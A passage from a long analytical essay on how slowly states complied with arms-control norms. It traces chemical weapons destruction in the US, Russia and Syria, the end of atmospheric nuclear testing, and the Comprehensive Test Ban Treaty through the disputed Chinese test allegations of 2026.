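The United States decided to destroy most of its chemical weapons before there was a treaty requiring it. In 1985 Congress ordered the army to destroy its ageing stock by 1994, partly to make room for a newer type of shell. The army opened its first full-scale destruction plant, on Johnston Atoll in the Pacific, in 1990, and finished the job in 2023, 38 years after the order. The treaty's inspections and deadlines probably helped to maintain funding after the Cold War.

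Gas rockets are dangerous to take apart because the agent sits next to an explosive charge and a motor full of propellant, and some of the old rockets leaked. Machines behind blast walls have to separate the parts and drain the agent. The plant then destroys the agent and treats the explosive, the metal and the liquid waste. The American stock lay at nine sites, and Congress forbade the army to move it across state lines, so the army needed nine plants, each with its own permits. In the mid-1980s the army expected to spend about $2 billion, but the final cost was roughly $40 billion.

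The US Army wanted to burn the agent, but people living near the depots feared the emissions. In Kentucky and Colorado they organised well enough that Congress stopped funding incinerators there in 1996 and told the Pentagon to test alternatives. The Pentagon eventually chose neutralisation, which breaks the agent down with hot water or a caustic solution, and then had to design, build and test two new plants. The Colorado plant began operating in 2016 and the Kentucky plant in 2019. These two sites held only about a tenth of the original stock.

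The protests explain only part of the delay. The incinerators the army built in Utah, Alabama, Oregon and Arkansas also ran past the first deadline, in 2007, and the last of them finished in January 2012. So the army's preferred method would have missed that deadline by nearly five years even without the opposition in Kentucky. The change of technology accounts for most of the eleven years after that. The article of the convention that sets the ten-year limit also requires states to give "the highest priority" to people's safety and the environment. Koplow notes the tension between these requirements but doesn't accept it as a legal excuse.

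Russia was delayed mainly by a lack of money. Its stockpile was spread across seven depots, the state was close to bankrupt in the late 1990s, and the first destruction plant, at Gorny near the Volga, did not open until December 2002. That year the G8 governments promised up to $20 billion over ten years to secure and destroy Soviet-era weapons, including chemical weapons, and Germany and the United States were among the countries that helped build plants. Countries with small stockpiles also had delays. Albania had only 16 tonnes but still finished late, reportedly because its incinerator burned out. In Libya, a heating unit failed in February 2011, and civil war and UN sanctions then prevented spare parts from arriving.

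A better-funded or more determined effort would surely have destroyed the United States' stockpile faster. But a government trying to keep its chemical weapons would hardly have declared them, let inspectors live beside them and paid billions to dismantle them. The Soviet government said in 1987 that it had stopped making chemical weapons, and the United States made its last in 1990, so both claimed to have stopped before the convention existed. The lag was therefore roughly zero for production and three decades for destroying existing stocks, and the longer figure is a poor measure of either country's resistance to the norm.

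### Syria's hidden weapons

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, a few weeks after the Ghouta attack. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and foreign ships had carried the last of them out by June 2014. This was far faster than disposal in Russia or the United States, but most of Syria's material was liquid in bulk containers, which needed no disassembly, and other governments supplied the ships and the destruction plants.

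Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons was false. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), inspectors have raised 26 problems with it since 2014 and had settled seven by February 2026. The other 19 involve potentially large quantities of chemical agent and munitions. Syria had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW had information about more than 100 others. According to SIPRI, the programme was thought to be gone by 2016. In 2021 the member states suspended some of Syria's rights under the convention, including its vote, but did not get a better declaration.

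The situation changed when Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. The new authorities invited the inspectors in, though the search went badly at times. Israel bombed known chemical weapons sites after Assad fell. In January 2026 a team travelled to the Aleppo area to examine 75 undeclared cylinders and learned that they had gone to a scrapyard a month earlier. At the scrapyard, the team found pieces that might have come from the cylinders. In March the OPCW had to evacuate its staff because of the war in Iran.

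In May, Syrian teams working with the inspectors found more than 70 rockets and aerial bombs and raw ingredients for sarin, according to a report carried by the radio station Hit 96.7. Flatoff's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (2026) reported that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta. In June, Syria amended its declaration to add another production facility, two storage sites and a chemical used in making nerve agents. The bombs and rockets awaiting destruction were empty, according to the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), a transcript of a Security Council meeting, but they still count as chemical weapons because the convention covers unfilled munitions.

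Inspectors confirmed the destruction of 42 of the bombs in August. In early November they identified what they believe is equipment for producing or using chemical weapons, according to *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026), a report by Syria's state news agency. The same agency announced the destruction of a first chemical missile on 26 November (Shatta, 2026, *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques*). Syria's ambassador to the OPCW told Flatoff's magazine that he didn't believe the country's declaration would ever be completely accurate.

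The inspectors deserve some credit for doubting the declaration from the start and keeping the case open for more than eleven years, but they could not find the weapons until a government wanted them found. The same thing had happened in Libya. Muammar Gaddafi's government declared a stock in 2004, and after his fall in 2011 the new authorities reported mustard gas shells that his government had left out. Russia has had no such change of government. In March 2018, less than six months after the OPCW certified that Russia's declared stock was gone, a nerve agent of the Novichok group poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal in England. Russia had never declared any such agent. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied responsibility.

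### The states outside and the lag

Four states are not parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention. Israel signed in 1993 but has not ratified, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have never signed. By Koplow's count, eight states were outside the convention in late 2012, and Angola, Myanmar, Somalia and Syria have since joined. South Sudan, independent since 2011, is not seriously suspected of having chemical weapons. Egypt used gas in Yemen and has long tied its accession to Israel's nuclear weapons. South Korea's defence ministry has estimated that North Korea holds between 2,500 and 5,000 tonnes of agents, which would be more than any declared stock except the Russian and American ones.

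For the stocks that states had declared by 2023, the lag is 30 years from when the convention opened for signature in January 1993, or 31 from when the text was adopted the previous September. Neither figure can be confirmed under the five-year rule until 2028. Both leave out old munitions for which the convention has separate rules, such as the shells that Japan abandoned in China in 1945 and is still digging up and destroying. They also leave out the weapons in Syria's new declaration, which came three years after the OPCW announced that the declared stocks had been destroyed.

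The lag for all states is at least 34 years from adoption. Neither it nor the lag for parties has ended, because Syria held confirmed chemical weapons in 2026. If Syria clears its last site and no other chemical weapons are confirmed, both lags would count as ended five years later, even if North Korea still had thousands of tonnes of unconfirmed weapons.

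## The end of nuclear tests in the atmosphere

A government can stop testing nuclear weapons by cancelling its next test, without dismantling anything. When the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom gave up atmospheric tests in 1963, they could also keep testing underground.

### Fallout

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, on Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its yield was 15 megatons, a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb and two to three times what its planners expected. The explosion spread radioactive debris, or fallout, over Rongelap, an inhabited atoll 110 miles away, and American forces took two days to evacuate the people there. According to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), a collection of declassified documents, they moved 236 islanders in all. Fallout also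 contaminated all 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, which was 14 miles outside the danger area the US Navy had marked. One of them died that September. The accident became public when the boat reached port two weeks after the test.

In a speech to parliament on 2 April, published as *Stand-still Agreement*, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, proposed that the nuclear powers stop test explosions at once, even if agreements on producing and storing the bombs had to wait. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected the idea within the month, arguing that the United States was ahead and that a pause would let Moscow catch up. President Eisenhower was more tempted. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," he told his advisers in May. But he was reluctant to overrule the officials who ran the nuclear programme.

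The number of nuclear tests rose from 16 in 1954 to 116 in 1958, according to Fedchenko's *Nuclear explosions, 1945–2017*, a count for SIPRI. The US Atomic Energy Commission denied that fallout was harming anyone, although its own studies had raised questions about strontium-90, a radioactive substance that was getting into food. By 1959 wheat and milk from the country's northern states contained radioactive material, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. American health agencies tentatively concluded in 2001 that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

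### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The Soviet Union announced in March 1958 that it would stop testing, but reserved the right to resume if the other powers kept testing. That summer, scientists from eight countries met in Geneva to work out how to police a ban. They concluded that a network of about 170 stations on land could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton, and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. In August Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. All three governments hurried through a last round of tests, and the Soviet Union finished on 3 November, three days after the treaty talks opened.

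The pause that followed was a moratorium. Each government declared its own halt, set its own conditions, and could resume testing without breaking a treaty. Eisenhower announced in December 1959 that the United States no longer considered itself bound, though it would give notice before testing. The Soviet government promised not to resume unless the Western powers did. France, which had made no promise, exploded its first bomb in the Algerian desert in February 1960.

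On 30 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing. It did so two days later, ending a 34-month pause that the United States and Britain had also kept. Soviet forces exploded 58 bombs in the atmosphere in the last four months of 1961, including the largest ever tested, at 50 megatons. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks after the first Soviet test and atmospheric tests the following April. At the meeting that approved the atmospheric series, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, only President Kennedy seemed to think that radiation in milk was a real problem. States carried out 178 tests in 1962, 117 of them in the atmosphere, and both figures remain the highest for any year.

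Semyon Tsarapkin, a Soviet negotiator, explained that his government had resumed testing because the United States was ahead and a pause would preserve its lead. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff had opposed a pause in 1954 because they feared losing that lead. The military on both sides was convinced that a halt favoured the enemy, and there was no treaty to break. The moratorium probably lasted as long as it did only because each government wanted the other to be blamed for ending it.

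### Ten days in Moscow

The main obstacle to a treaty was underground testing. The tremor from a small buried explosion can be mistaken for an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. It first asked for about 20 visits a year to Soviet territory and eventually came down to seven. The Soviet Union offered three at most. Its leader, Khrushchev, regarded inspectors as spies. According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), he admitted in his memoirs that they would have discovered how weak his country was.

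American demands for inspection also rested partly on a mistake. After a series of underground tests in 1958, US Air Force analysts concluded that small explosions were much harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva scientists had thought. The analysts had overestimated how many small earthquakes occurred in the Soviet Union, and their work was so secret that several years passed before anyone found the error.

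An explosion in the open air could be detected without inspectors, because its debris drifts across borders, where aircraft can collect it, and distant instruments can pick up its pressure wave. A ban limited to such tests therefore did not need the inspections that had blocked a wider one. Eisenhower proposed a limited ban in April 1959, and Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, did so again in 1961 and 1962. The Soviet Union refused each time, but Khrushchev accepted the idea in a speech on 2 July 1963.

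Two changes probably explain why he did so then. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had brought both governments close to nuclear war, and both wanted to show that they could cooperate. The Soviet Union had also fallen out with China, which was building a bomb. Averell Harriman, the American negotiator in Moscow, believed that Khrushchev wanted to isolate China as the country that refused to sign. Kennedy hoped for the same result, and his advisers discussed joint military action with Moscow against the Chinese programme. Sokov (2025), in *Lessons Learned and Not Learned from Cold War Arms Control Negotiations*, treats the treaty as proof that deadlocked talks are worth continuing, since the results of these talks were ready to use when the politics changed.

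The talks opened in Moscow on 15 July 1963. At the start, Khrushchev ruled out all inspections, so the delegates turned to the limited draft that the Western powers had offered in August 1962. The United States dropped a clause allowing peaceful nuclear explosions, and in return the Soviet Union accepted a clause allowing states to withdraw. The delegates initialled the text on 25 July, eight years after the first test-ban talks.

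The Partial Test Ban Treaty, also known as the Limited Test Ban Treaty, forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water. It also forbids underground explosions that spread radioactive debris beyond the borders of the state that sets them off. Other underground tests remained legal, and governments did not agree to ban them until 1996. The treaty does not provide for inspectors.

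The treaty still allowed underground tests, which helped it through the US Senate. The Joint Chiefs wanted to test in every environment, and their opposition could have defeated the treaty. They accepted it after the White House promised to continue testing and to improve its means of detecting foreign tests. In August 1963, before the Senate had voted, American officials were already preparing a series of larger underground tests. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

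### Where the tests went

Fedchenko's yearly figures show the move underground. His atmospheric column includes a few tests under water.

| Year | In the atmosphere | Underground | States testing in the atmosphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 50 | 5 | United States, Soviet Union, United Kingdom |
| 1958 | 101 | 15 | United States, Soviet Union, United Kingdom |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 1960 | 3 | 0 | France |
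| 1961 | 59 | 12 | Soviet Union, France |
| 1962 | 117 | 61 | United States, Soviet Union |
| 1963 | 4 | 46 | United States, before the treaty |
| 1964 | 1 | 59 | China |
| 1965 | 1 | 57 | China |
| 1966 | 9 | 67 | France, China |
| 1974 | 10 | 45 | France, China |
| 1975 | 0 | 44 | none |
| 1980 | 1 | 53 | China |
| 1981 | 0 | 50 | none |

In the ten years ending in 1963, states carried out 546 nuclear tests, 406 of them in the atmosphere. In the ten years after the 1963 test ban treaty, the total rose slightly to 626, but only 51 were in the atmosphere. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, concludes that the treaty did little to limit the superpowers' arms race but slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive.

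Underground testing was less convenient for the Soviet Union than for the United States. The United States had carried out 57 underground tests in 1962 alone, while the Soviet Union had carried out only two before it signed the treaty. It carried out nine in 1964, and its yearly total never again approached the 79 tests of 1962. The treaty therefore seems to have hindered the Soviet programme, at least for a few years. But Soviet scientists had just exploded 136 bombs in the atmosphere in sixteen months, and they could spend some time studying the results.

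Some Soviet and American underground tests also leaked radioactive debris. In January 1965 a Soviet explosion meant to dig a reservoir in Kazakhstan sent debris as far as Japan. State Department officials privately counted Soviet leaks as "technical violations", according to the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013), but a "gentlemen's agreement" kept both superpowers from criticising each other in public. The officials took the treaty seriously enough to worry that a secret Pentagon programme to monitor French tests might break it, because it bars parties from taking part in other states' forbidden explosions.

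### France and China

Neither France nor China signed the treaty, which both regarded as hypocrisy by states that had finished their own atmospheric tests. Some had hoped the treaty would stop China from testing, but China exploded its first bomb on 16 October 1964, fourteen months after the signing, and carried out 22 more tests in the atmosphere.

France tested four times in the atmosphere in Algeria in 1960 and 1961, then 13 times underground there up to 1966. Algeria had become independent in 1962, and France had to give up its desert sites. It moved to Mururoa and Fangataufa, two atolls in French Polynesia, and resumed atmospheric testing. It carried out 46 atmospheric tests there between 1966 and 1974, including its first hydrogen bomb test in 1968.

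Australia and New Zealand objected to the fallout, which French officials called negligible. In May 1973 both countries sued France at the International Court of Justice, the UN court in The Hague that hears disputes between states. France answered that the Court had no jurisdiction and did not appear. In June the Court ordered France to avoid tests that dropped fallout on Australian territory while the case was pending, and made a similar order for New Zealand. France tested anyway that July and August, and again from June to September 1974 (International Court of Justice, 1974). In January 1974 France withdrew its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction.

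On 8 June 1974 the office of France's new president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, announced that France expected to move its nuclear tests underground after that summer's series. The foreign minister told the UN in September that French technology now made this possible. Australia's attorney-general complained that the statements did not rule out a return to atmospheric testing. But in December the International Court of Justice ruled by nine votes to six, in *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)* (1974), that they were a binding commitment. It held that Australia had obtained what it wanted, so there was nothing left to decide, and it ended New Zealand's case the same way. France then carried out 147 tests under the atolls, the last in 1996. When New Zealand tried to reopen its case in 1995, the court refused because the original dispute had concerned only atmospheric tests.

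The law is unlikely to have stopped France's atmospheric tests. France tested twice in defiance of the Court's order and held its last atmospheric test three months before the judgment. The judgment may have made it harder for France to resume these tests, because it turned a change of policy into a legal obligation, but there is no sign that France wanted to resume them.

France's mastery of underground testing fits the dates better and is the reason the French government gave for ending atmospheric tests. France had already exploded small bombs inside a Saharan mountain, and by 1974 it had presumably learned to explode larger ones under an atoll. But being able to test underground does not explain why France chose to, since atmospheric tests were cheaper. The motive was most likely outside pressure. New Zealand had sent a frigate to the test area in 1973, Australian unions had boycotted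 French goods, and Peru had broken off diplomatic relations. A French minister had told parliament that May that protests would not change the programme, but they probably did lead France to move its tests underground once it could.

China's motives are harder to establish. No state took it to court, and it had not signed a treaty banning atmospheric tests. It carried out four underground tests between 1969 and 1978 while continuing to test in the atmosphere. Its last atmospheric test was on 16 October 1980, and all 18 of its later tests were underground. It did not publicly promise to end atmospheric tests until March 1986, more than five years after its last one. Foreign pressure may have had more influence by 1980, because China was seeking trade and better relations with Japan and the West. The slow pace of its underground programme suggests that the timing also depended on its ability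 to test underground.

Each of the five states that gave up atmospheric testing had already exploded at least two bombs underground. This supports the view that states needed a substitute before they would stop, though the Soviet Union had very little experience of underground testing when it signed the treaty. No state has since begun a nuclear programme with an atmospheric test. India and Pakistan, which are parties to the treaty, and North Korea, which is not, have tested only underground. North Korea's foreign minister suggested in September 2017 that it might explode a hydrogen bomb over the Pacific, but it has not done so. The rule began as an agreement among three governments, but it seems to have gained some influence over states that never accepted it.

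### The lag

For the original parties the lag is zero. The last American tests in the atmosphere took place a few weeks before the Moscow talks, the last Soviet ones in 1962 and the last British one in 1958. For all states the lag is 17 years, from the treaty in 1963 to the last atmospheric test in 1980. The five-year rule would not have misled anyone here, unlike in the case of gas, because the longest gap in atmospheric testing before 1980 was one calendar year, 1975. Counting from Nehru's speech in 1954 would give lags of nine years for the original parties and 26 for all states.

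The original parties' lag of zero counts only explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Including leaks from underground tests would probably extend their lag into the 1980s. A lag of zero for all the treaty's parties also leaves out the Vela flash of 1979, although the Arms Control Association calls the independent experts' evidence for a nuclear test strong.

Accusations of secret testing since then have concerned underground explosions. In February 2026 the United States accused China of hiding a June 2020 test by setting it off in a large underground chamber (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026, *Key Issues for the 2026 NPT Review Conference*). China denied the accusation.

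## The ban on all nuclear test explosions

The 1963 treaty left underground testing legal, and the superpowers continued it for almost three decades. President Carter tried to negotiate a complete ban with Moscow from 1977 to 1980, but the talks failed as relations worsened over the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Governments agreed on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. It is still not in force, but only three states have announced a nuclear explosion since then, most recently in September 2017.

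### Zero yield

The nuclear powers had promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 to work towards ending the arms race, and states without nuclear weapons regarded a test ban as part of that promise. In 1995 the treaty's members had to decide whether to extend it. According to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats* (2025), the nuclear powers' support for a test ban by the end of 1996 helped win an indefinite extension.

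The negotiators in Geneva had to decide how small an explosion the treaty should forbid. In 1993 the US Defense Department favoured allowing tests of up to 500 tons of TNT equivalent, and the American weapons laboratories also wanted the treaty to permit some tests below one kiloton, according to *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing* (Schneider, 2026), a paper by a former Pentagon official. In 1995 President Clinton decided to insist on a ban at any yield, and the other nuclear powers eventually agreed.

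Article I bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" but does not define either. The negotiators understood the ban to cover any self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction, according to the Deep Cuts Commission, a group of American, German and Russian arms control experts. In such a reaction, each round of splitting atoms sets off a larger one. The treaty permits subcritical experiments, in which chemical explosives squeeze plutonium but the chain reaction dies out. It forbids hydronuclear tests, in which the reaction sustains itself but releases very little energy, often less than 0.1 ton of TNT equivalent.

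Russia's view of hydronuclear tests has been somewhat unclear. Viktor Mikhailov, its atomic energy minister in the 1990s, defended them as a way to keep weapons reliable, and Schneider believes that Russia counts only releases of a ton or more as nuclear tests. But in 2017 Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, co-wrote an article stating that the ban applies "whatever the yield". This publicly commits the Russian government to the zero-yield rule, though Russian weapon designers may not always have agreed with it.

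### The 44 states

IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), an article from an international physicians' movement, recounts that the talks ended without agreement on 9 August 1996 because India opposed the draft and the Conference on Disarmament decides by consensus. Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. The Assembly adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3, with five abstentions. The treaty opened for signature two weeks later, and 71 states signed on the first day, including the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China.

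The General Assembly could bypass India's veto on adoption, but the text gave India a second veto, over entry into force. Under Article XIV the treaty enters into force 180 days after 44 named states have ratified it. These are the states that took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. Britain, China and Russia, among others, wanted the ban to bind India, Israel and Pakistan, but the rule allows any of the 44 to hold up the treaty for everybody.

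The treaty still needs ratification by nine states before it can enter into force. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed it, while India, North Korea and Pakistan have not. The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48, after a short and partisan debate. Approval required a two-thirds majority. Opponents doubted that the United States could maintain its warheads without testing them, or that the monitoring network could detect cheating. The warhead maintenance programme and the monitoring network were both unfinished at the time. Democratic presidents have since supported ratifying the treaty, but Republican ones have not, and in 2018 the Trump administration announced that it would not seek ratification.

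Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in the autumn of 2023. Officials cited the United States' failure to ratify for more than two decades and warned that Russia was ready to test if the United States tested, according to Mukhatzhanova and Alvira. China has never ratified, and most observers expect it to wait for the United States to ratify first.

The Arms Control Association argues that Article 18 of the Vienna Convention still forbids all signatories from testing, and the five recognised nuclear powers said in 2016 that a test would defeat the test-ban treaty's object and purpose. But a signatory can renounce the treaty, and for a state that has ratified, the duty applies only if entry into force "is not unduly delayed". After 30 years, a government that wanted to test could make a legal case on either ground.

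### What the network can detect

A preparatory commission in Vienna has been building the treaty's monitoring system since 1997. It plans to have 337 stations and laboratories, and more than 90 per cent are ready. Seismic stations record waves in the ground, underwater microphones record sound in the oceans, and other instruments detect very low-frequency sound in the air. Other stations sample the air for radioactive particles and gases, which can prove that an explosion was nuclear. The network detected all six of North Korea's tests.

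Robert Floyd, who heads the commission, puts the system's detection threshold at about 500 tons of TNT equivalent. The threshold can be much lower at known test sites, where analysts can compare a new signal with records of old explosions. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, cites a 2020 report by two experts at Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, that put the threshold at these sites at a few tons or less.

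A state can also muffle a test by decoupling it, which means setting off the device in a large underground cavity so that less of the shock passes into the rock. The largest recorded reduction in apparent yield was a factor of 70, in a salt dome. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 2012 that the factor would be 20 to 40 in harder rock, so a 400-ton explosion in granite could look like one of 10 to 20 tons. Schneider objects that the 500-ton threshold assumes nobody is trying to hide the test, and he is right about small explosions. Larger tests are harder to hide this way because the cavity has to grow with the yield.

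A 2002 table by the Academy, which the Arms Control Association reprints, compares what a state could gain from testing with its chance of escaping detection.

| Yield | Could a state hide it? | Gain for a state with little testing experience | Gain for a state with much experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1 ton | probably | basic safety tests, with difficulty | also proof of fission designs of about 10 tons |
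| 0.1 to 10 tons | probably | basic safety tests | also proof of fission designs of about 100 tons |
| 10 tons to 1–2 kilotons | in some circumstances | slightly better fission bombs | partial development of the first stage of a hydrogen bomb |
| 1–2 to 20 kilotons | unlikely | small boosted bombs, and in time some hydrogen bombs | full tests of some first stages and small hydrogen bombs |
| Over 20 kilotons | no | in time, full-scale hydrogen bombs | new types of hydrogen bomb |

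A boosted bomb uses a little fusion fuel to make the fission more efficient. A new nuclear state cannot hide the tests it would learn most from, so the monitoring network is a good safeguard against new hydrogen bombs but a poor one against small tests by experienced states.

The treaty allows short-notice on-site inspections to check doubtful cases, but only after it enters into force. Floyd told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, rehearsed an inspection in Namibia in November 2026, using planted evidence and no nuclear material. Money is also short, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026).

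### Who stopped, and when

The number of tests in this table follows the Arms Control Association, which counts explosions set off together as one test.

| State | Tests | Last test | Relation to the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 715 | October 1990 | Russia signed in 1996, ratified in 2000, withdrew ratification in 2023 |
| United Kingdom | 45 | November 1991 | ratified in 1998 |
| United States | 1,030 | September 1992 | signed only |
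| France | 210 | January 1996 | ratified in 1998 |
| China | 45 | July 1996 | signed only |
| India | 3 | May 1998 | never signed |
| Pakistan | 2 | May 1998 | never signed |
| North Korea | 6 | September 2017 | never signed |

From 1945 until the treaty's adoption, states carried out about 40 tests a year. In the 30 years since, they have announced ten, all by states that never signed the treaty.

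The five older nuclear powers had all stopped testing before the General Assembly voted on the ban, though China had stopped only six weeks earlier. In Kazakhstan a protest movement pressed Moscow to close the Semipalatinsk test site, and in October 1991 the Soviet government declared a one-year moratorium. American campaigners then persuaded Congress to respond, and in 1992 it attached a moratorium to a spending bill that President George H. W. Bush reluctantly signed. Britain tested in Nevada, so the American pause stopped British tests as well. The tower for a joint test called Icecap still stands there unused. France paused in 1992, resumed under President Chirac in 1995 despite worldwide protests, and stopped for good after six more explosions.

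India tested nuclear weapons on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan responded with its own tests on 28 and 30 May. The Security Council condemned both countries' tests, and the United States imposed sanctions. Both governments soon announced moratoria, which they have kept. In September, India's prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, told the UN that India had "already accepted the basic obligation" of the test-ban treaty, although it refused to sign it.

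North Korea tested in 2006, 2009 and 2013, twice in 2016, and on 3 September 2017, each time despite international condemnation. The last explosion, its largest, was probably well over 100 kilotons. In April 2018, before talks with the United States, North Korea announced a moratorium on testing. Kim Jong Un said at the end of 2019 that he no longer felt bound by it, but the country has not tested since.

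### Why they stopped

The Arms Control Association credits the treaty with establishing a norm that makes testing politically damaging, even for states outside it. India and Pakistan are the best evidence for this. Both stopped after a single round of tests, even though they were at an early stage and still had much to learn from testing. Some Indian scientists even doubted that their country's hydrogen bomb had worked properly. Sanctions and the wish for better relations with Washington would also explain why the two countries stopped, but governments would hardly have punished the tests so heavily without a norm against them. North Korea, already isolated and under sanctions, had less to lose by testing.

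The norm is a less convincing explanation for the United States and Russia, which had good substitutes for testing and long records of past tests. American laboratories combine old test data with computer simulation and subcritical experiments, and their directors have had to certify the stockpile every year since 1996. They last did so on 22 September 2025, according to *Is Nuclear Testing Needed?*, an article from the American diplomats' association, AFSA. The simulation programme was still unproven when the Senate debated the treaty in 1999, so it cannot explain why the United States stopped testing in 1992, but it helps explain why the halt lasted. India and Pakistan had no comparable programme when they stopped.

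A ban also preserves the lead of whichever state has tested most. Experts told Defense News that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and catch up (Losey 2025). In 1954 the American Joint Chiefs had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same lead. After a thousand tests, one more explosion taught American designers little, while China, with 45, had more to learn. The argument therefore doesn't easily explain why China accepted a freeze that left it far behind. However, China had hurried through a last series of tests during the talks, and it had reasons to avoid being the only major power still testing.

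The United States and Russia have probably refrained from testing mostly out of self-interest, while the consequences of defying other governments have done more to restrain India and Pakistan. It is harder to know whether the norm could stop a great power that wanted to test, because until recently none had shown much sign of wanting to.

### Testing "on an equal basis"

On 30 October 2025, hours before meeting China's president, Xi Jinping, Donald Trump wrote on social media that he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" because of other countries' programmes. The next day, in a UN committee, the United States cast the only vote against the yearly resolution supporting the treaty, while 174 states voted for the resolution. Trump did not say what kind of tests he meant. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, suggested that they would be "non-critical" tests,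 which the United States already carries out. A former deputy head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that maintains American warheads, wrote in Just Security that the government apparently had no plan for an explosive test. President Putin asked his officials to consider preparing Russian tests and promised to respond in kind to any American test.

American officials had complained about secret testing before Trump's order. In 2019 the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably not keeping to the zero-yield standard, but when a reporter pressed him, he said only that Russia had the capability. Russia denied the charge. The State Department also raised concerns about China that year and repeated them in its reports under President Biden.

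On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and hidden it by decoupling. He also said China had been preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. Later that month his colleague Christopher Yeaw said a seismic station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan had recorded a probable explosion of magnitude 2.75 at Lop Nur, China's old test site. He ruled out mining and earthquakes.

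The public evidence is limited. Floyd confirmed that his network had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart, but said they were far too weak for the network to identify their cause. Norsar, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found one signal with strong compressional waves and weaker shear waves. Explosions tend to produce this pattern because they push outwards in all directions, whereas in an earthquake the rock slips sideways. But earthquakes can look the same when only one good station has recorded them, and Norsar could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. Schneider suggests that the two events may have been two bombs, which does not fit Yeaw's description of a single explosion. The estimated locations that Schneider quotes are about 60 kilometres apart, though such estimates are rough for weak signals.

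American officials say they have other, unpublished evidence. Satellite images from 2020 show new digging at a Lop Nur tunnel, and later ones show fresh boreholes. This work could be preparation for nuclear tests or for subcritical experiments, which China is legally allowed to carry out. American suspicions have been wrong before. In 1997 officials suspected that a tremor near the Arctic site of Novaya Zemlya was a Russian nuclear test, but a panel of experts later concluded that it was not. China called the new accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for American tests, but it has not explained the seismic events.

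The size of the alleged test matters to the argument about how to respond. US officials put it at 10 tons, according to *Two Nuclear Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, an essay by Kimball (2026), the director of the Arms Control Association. If that is the apparent yield of a decoupled explosion in rock, the real yield would be 200 to 400 tons. Kimball's association calls hydronuclear tests nearly useless to advanced nuclear states, but the Academy's 2012 report found that larger tests, between 100 tons and a kiloton, could help a state improve its weapon designs. Schneider argues on similar grounds that the United States should test too. Kimball replies that US tests would set off a round of testing from which US adversaries would gain most. He would prefer that the nuclear powers monitor each other's subcritical experiments with radiation detectors, an idea that the head of the NNSA floated in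 2023. This would require no treaty and would address the small explosions that the network misses.

American preparations so far are modest. An NNSA memo of 11 February 2026 told staff to carry out the president's testing order, listing it among objectives for the end of 2028, but left the next steps undecided (Liang, 2026). The Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor reported that the agency would need 24 to 36 months for a full underground test and six to ten months for a simple one. The Arms Control Association estimates at least 18 months even for a demonstration. In August, Yeaw said that the suspected Chinese tests justified preparing to resume explosive testing (Salem, 2026). On 30 September, the agency set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to learn how to recognise decoupled tests (NNSA, 2026).

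Diplomacy might help prevent renewed testing. In October CNN reported that China had proposed mutual visits to nuclear facilities, according to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026). The Russian news agency Sputnik, citing Western media, reported that Washington was also willing to discuss visits to test sites. But the Russian broadcaster Vesti reported that a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman had denied that any such talks were under way. Congress may do more than diplomacy to restrain testing. Members introduced bills to block it within days of Trump's order, and Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, after the elections described in Arms Control Association's *U.S. Midterm Elections Augur Oversight Shift* (2026). Congress also initiated the 1992 moratorium, against the president's wishes.

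### The lag

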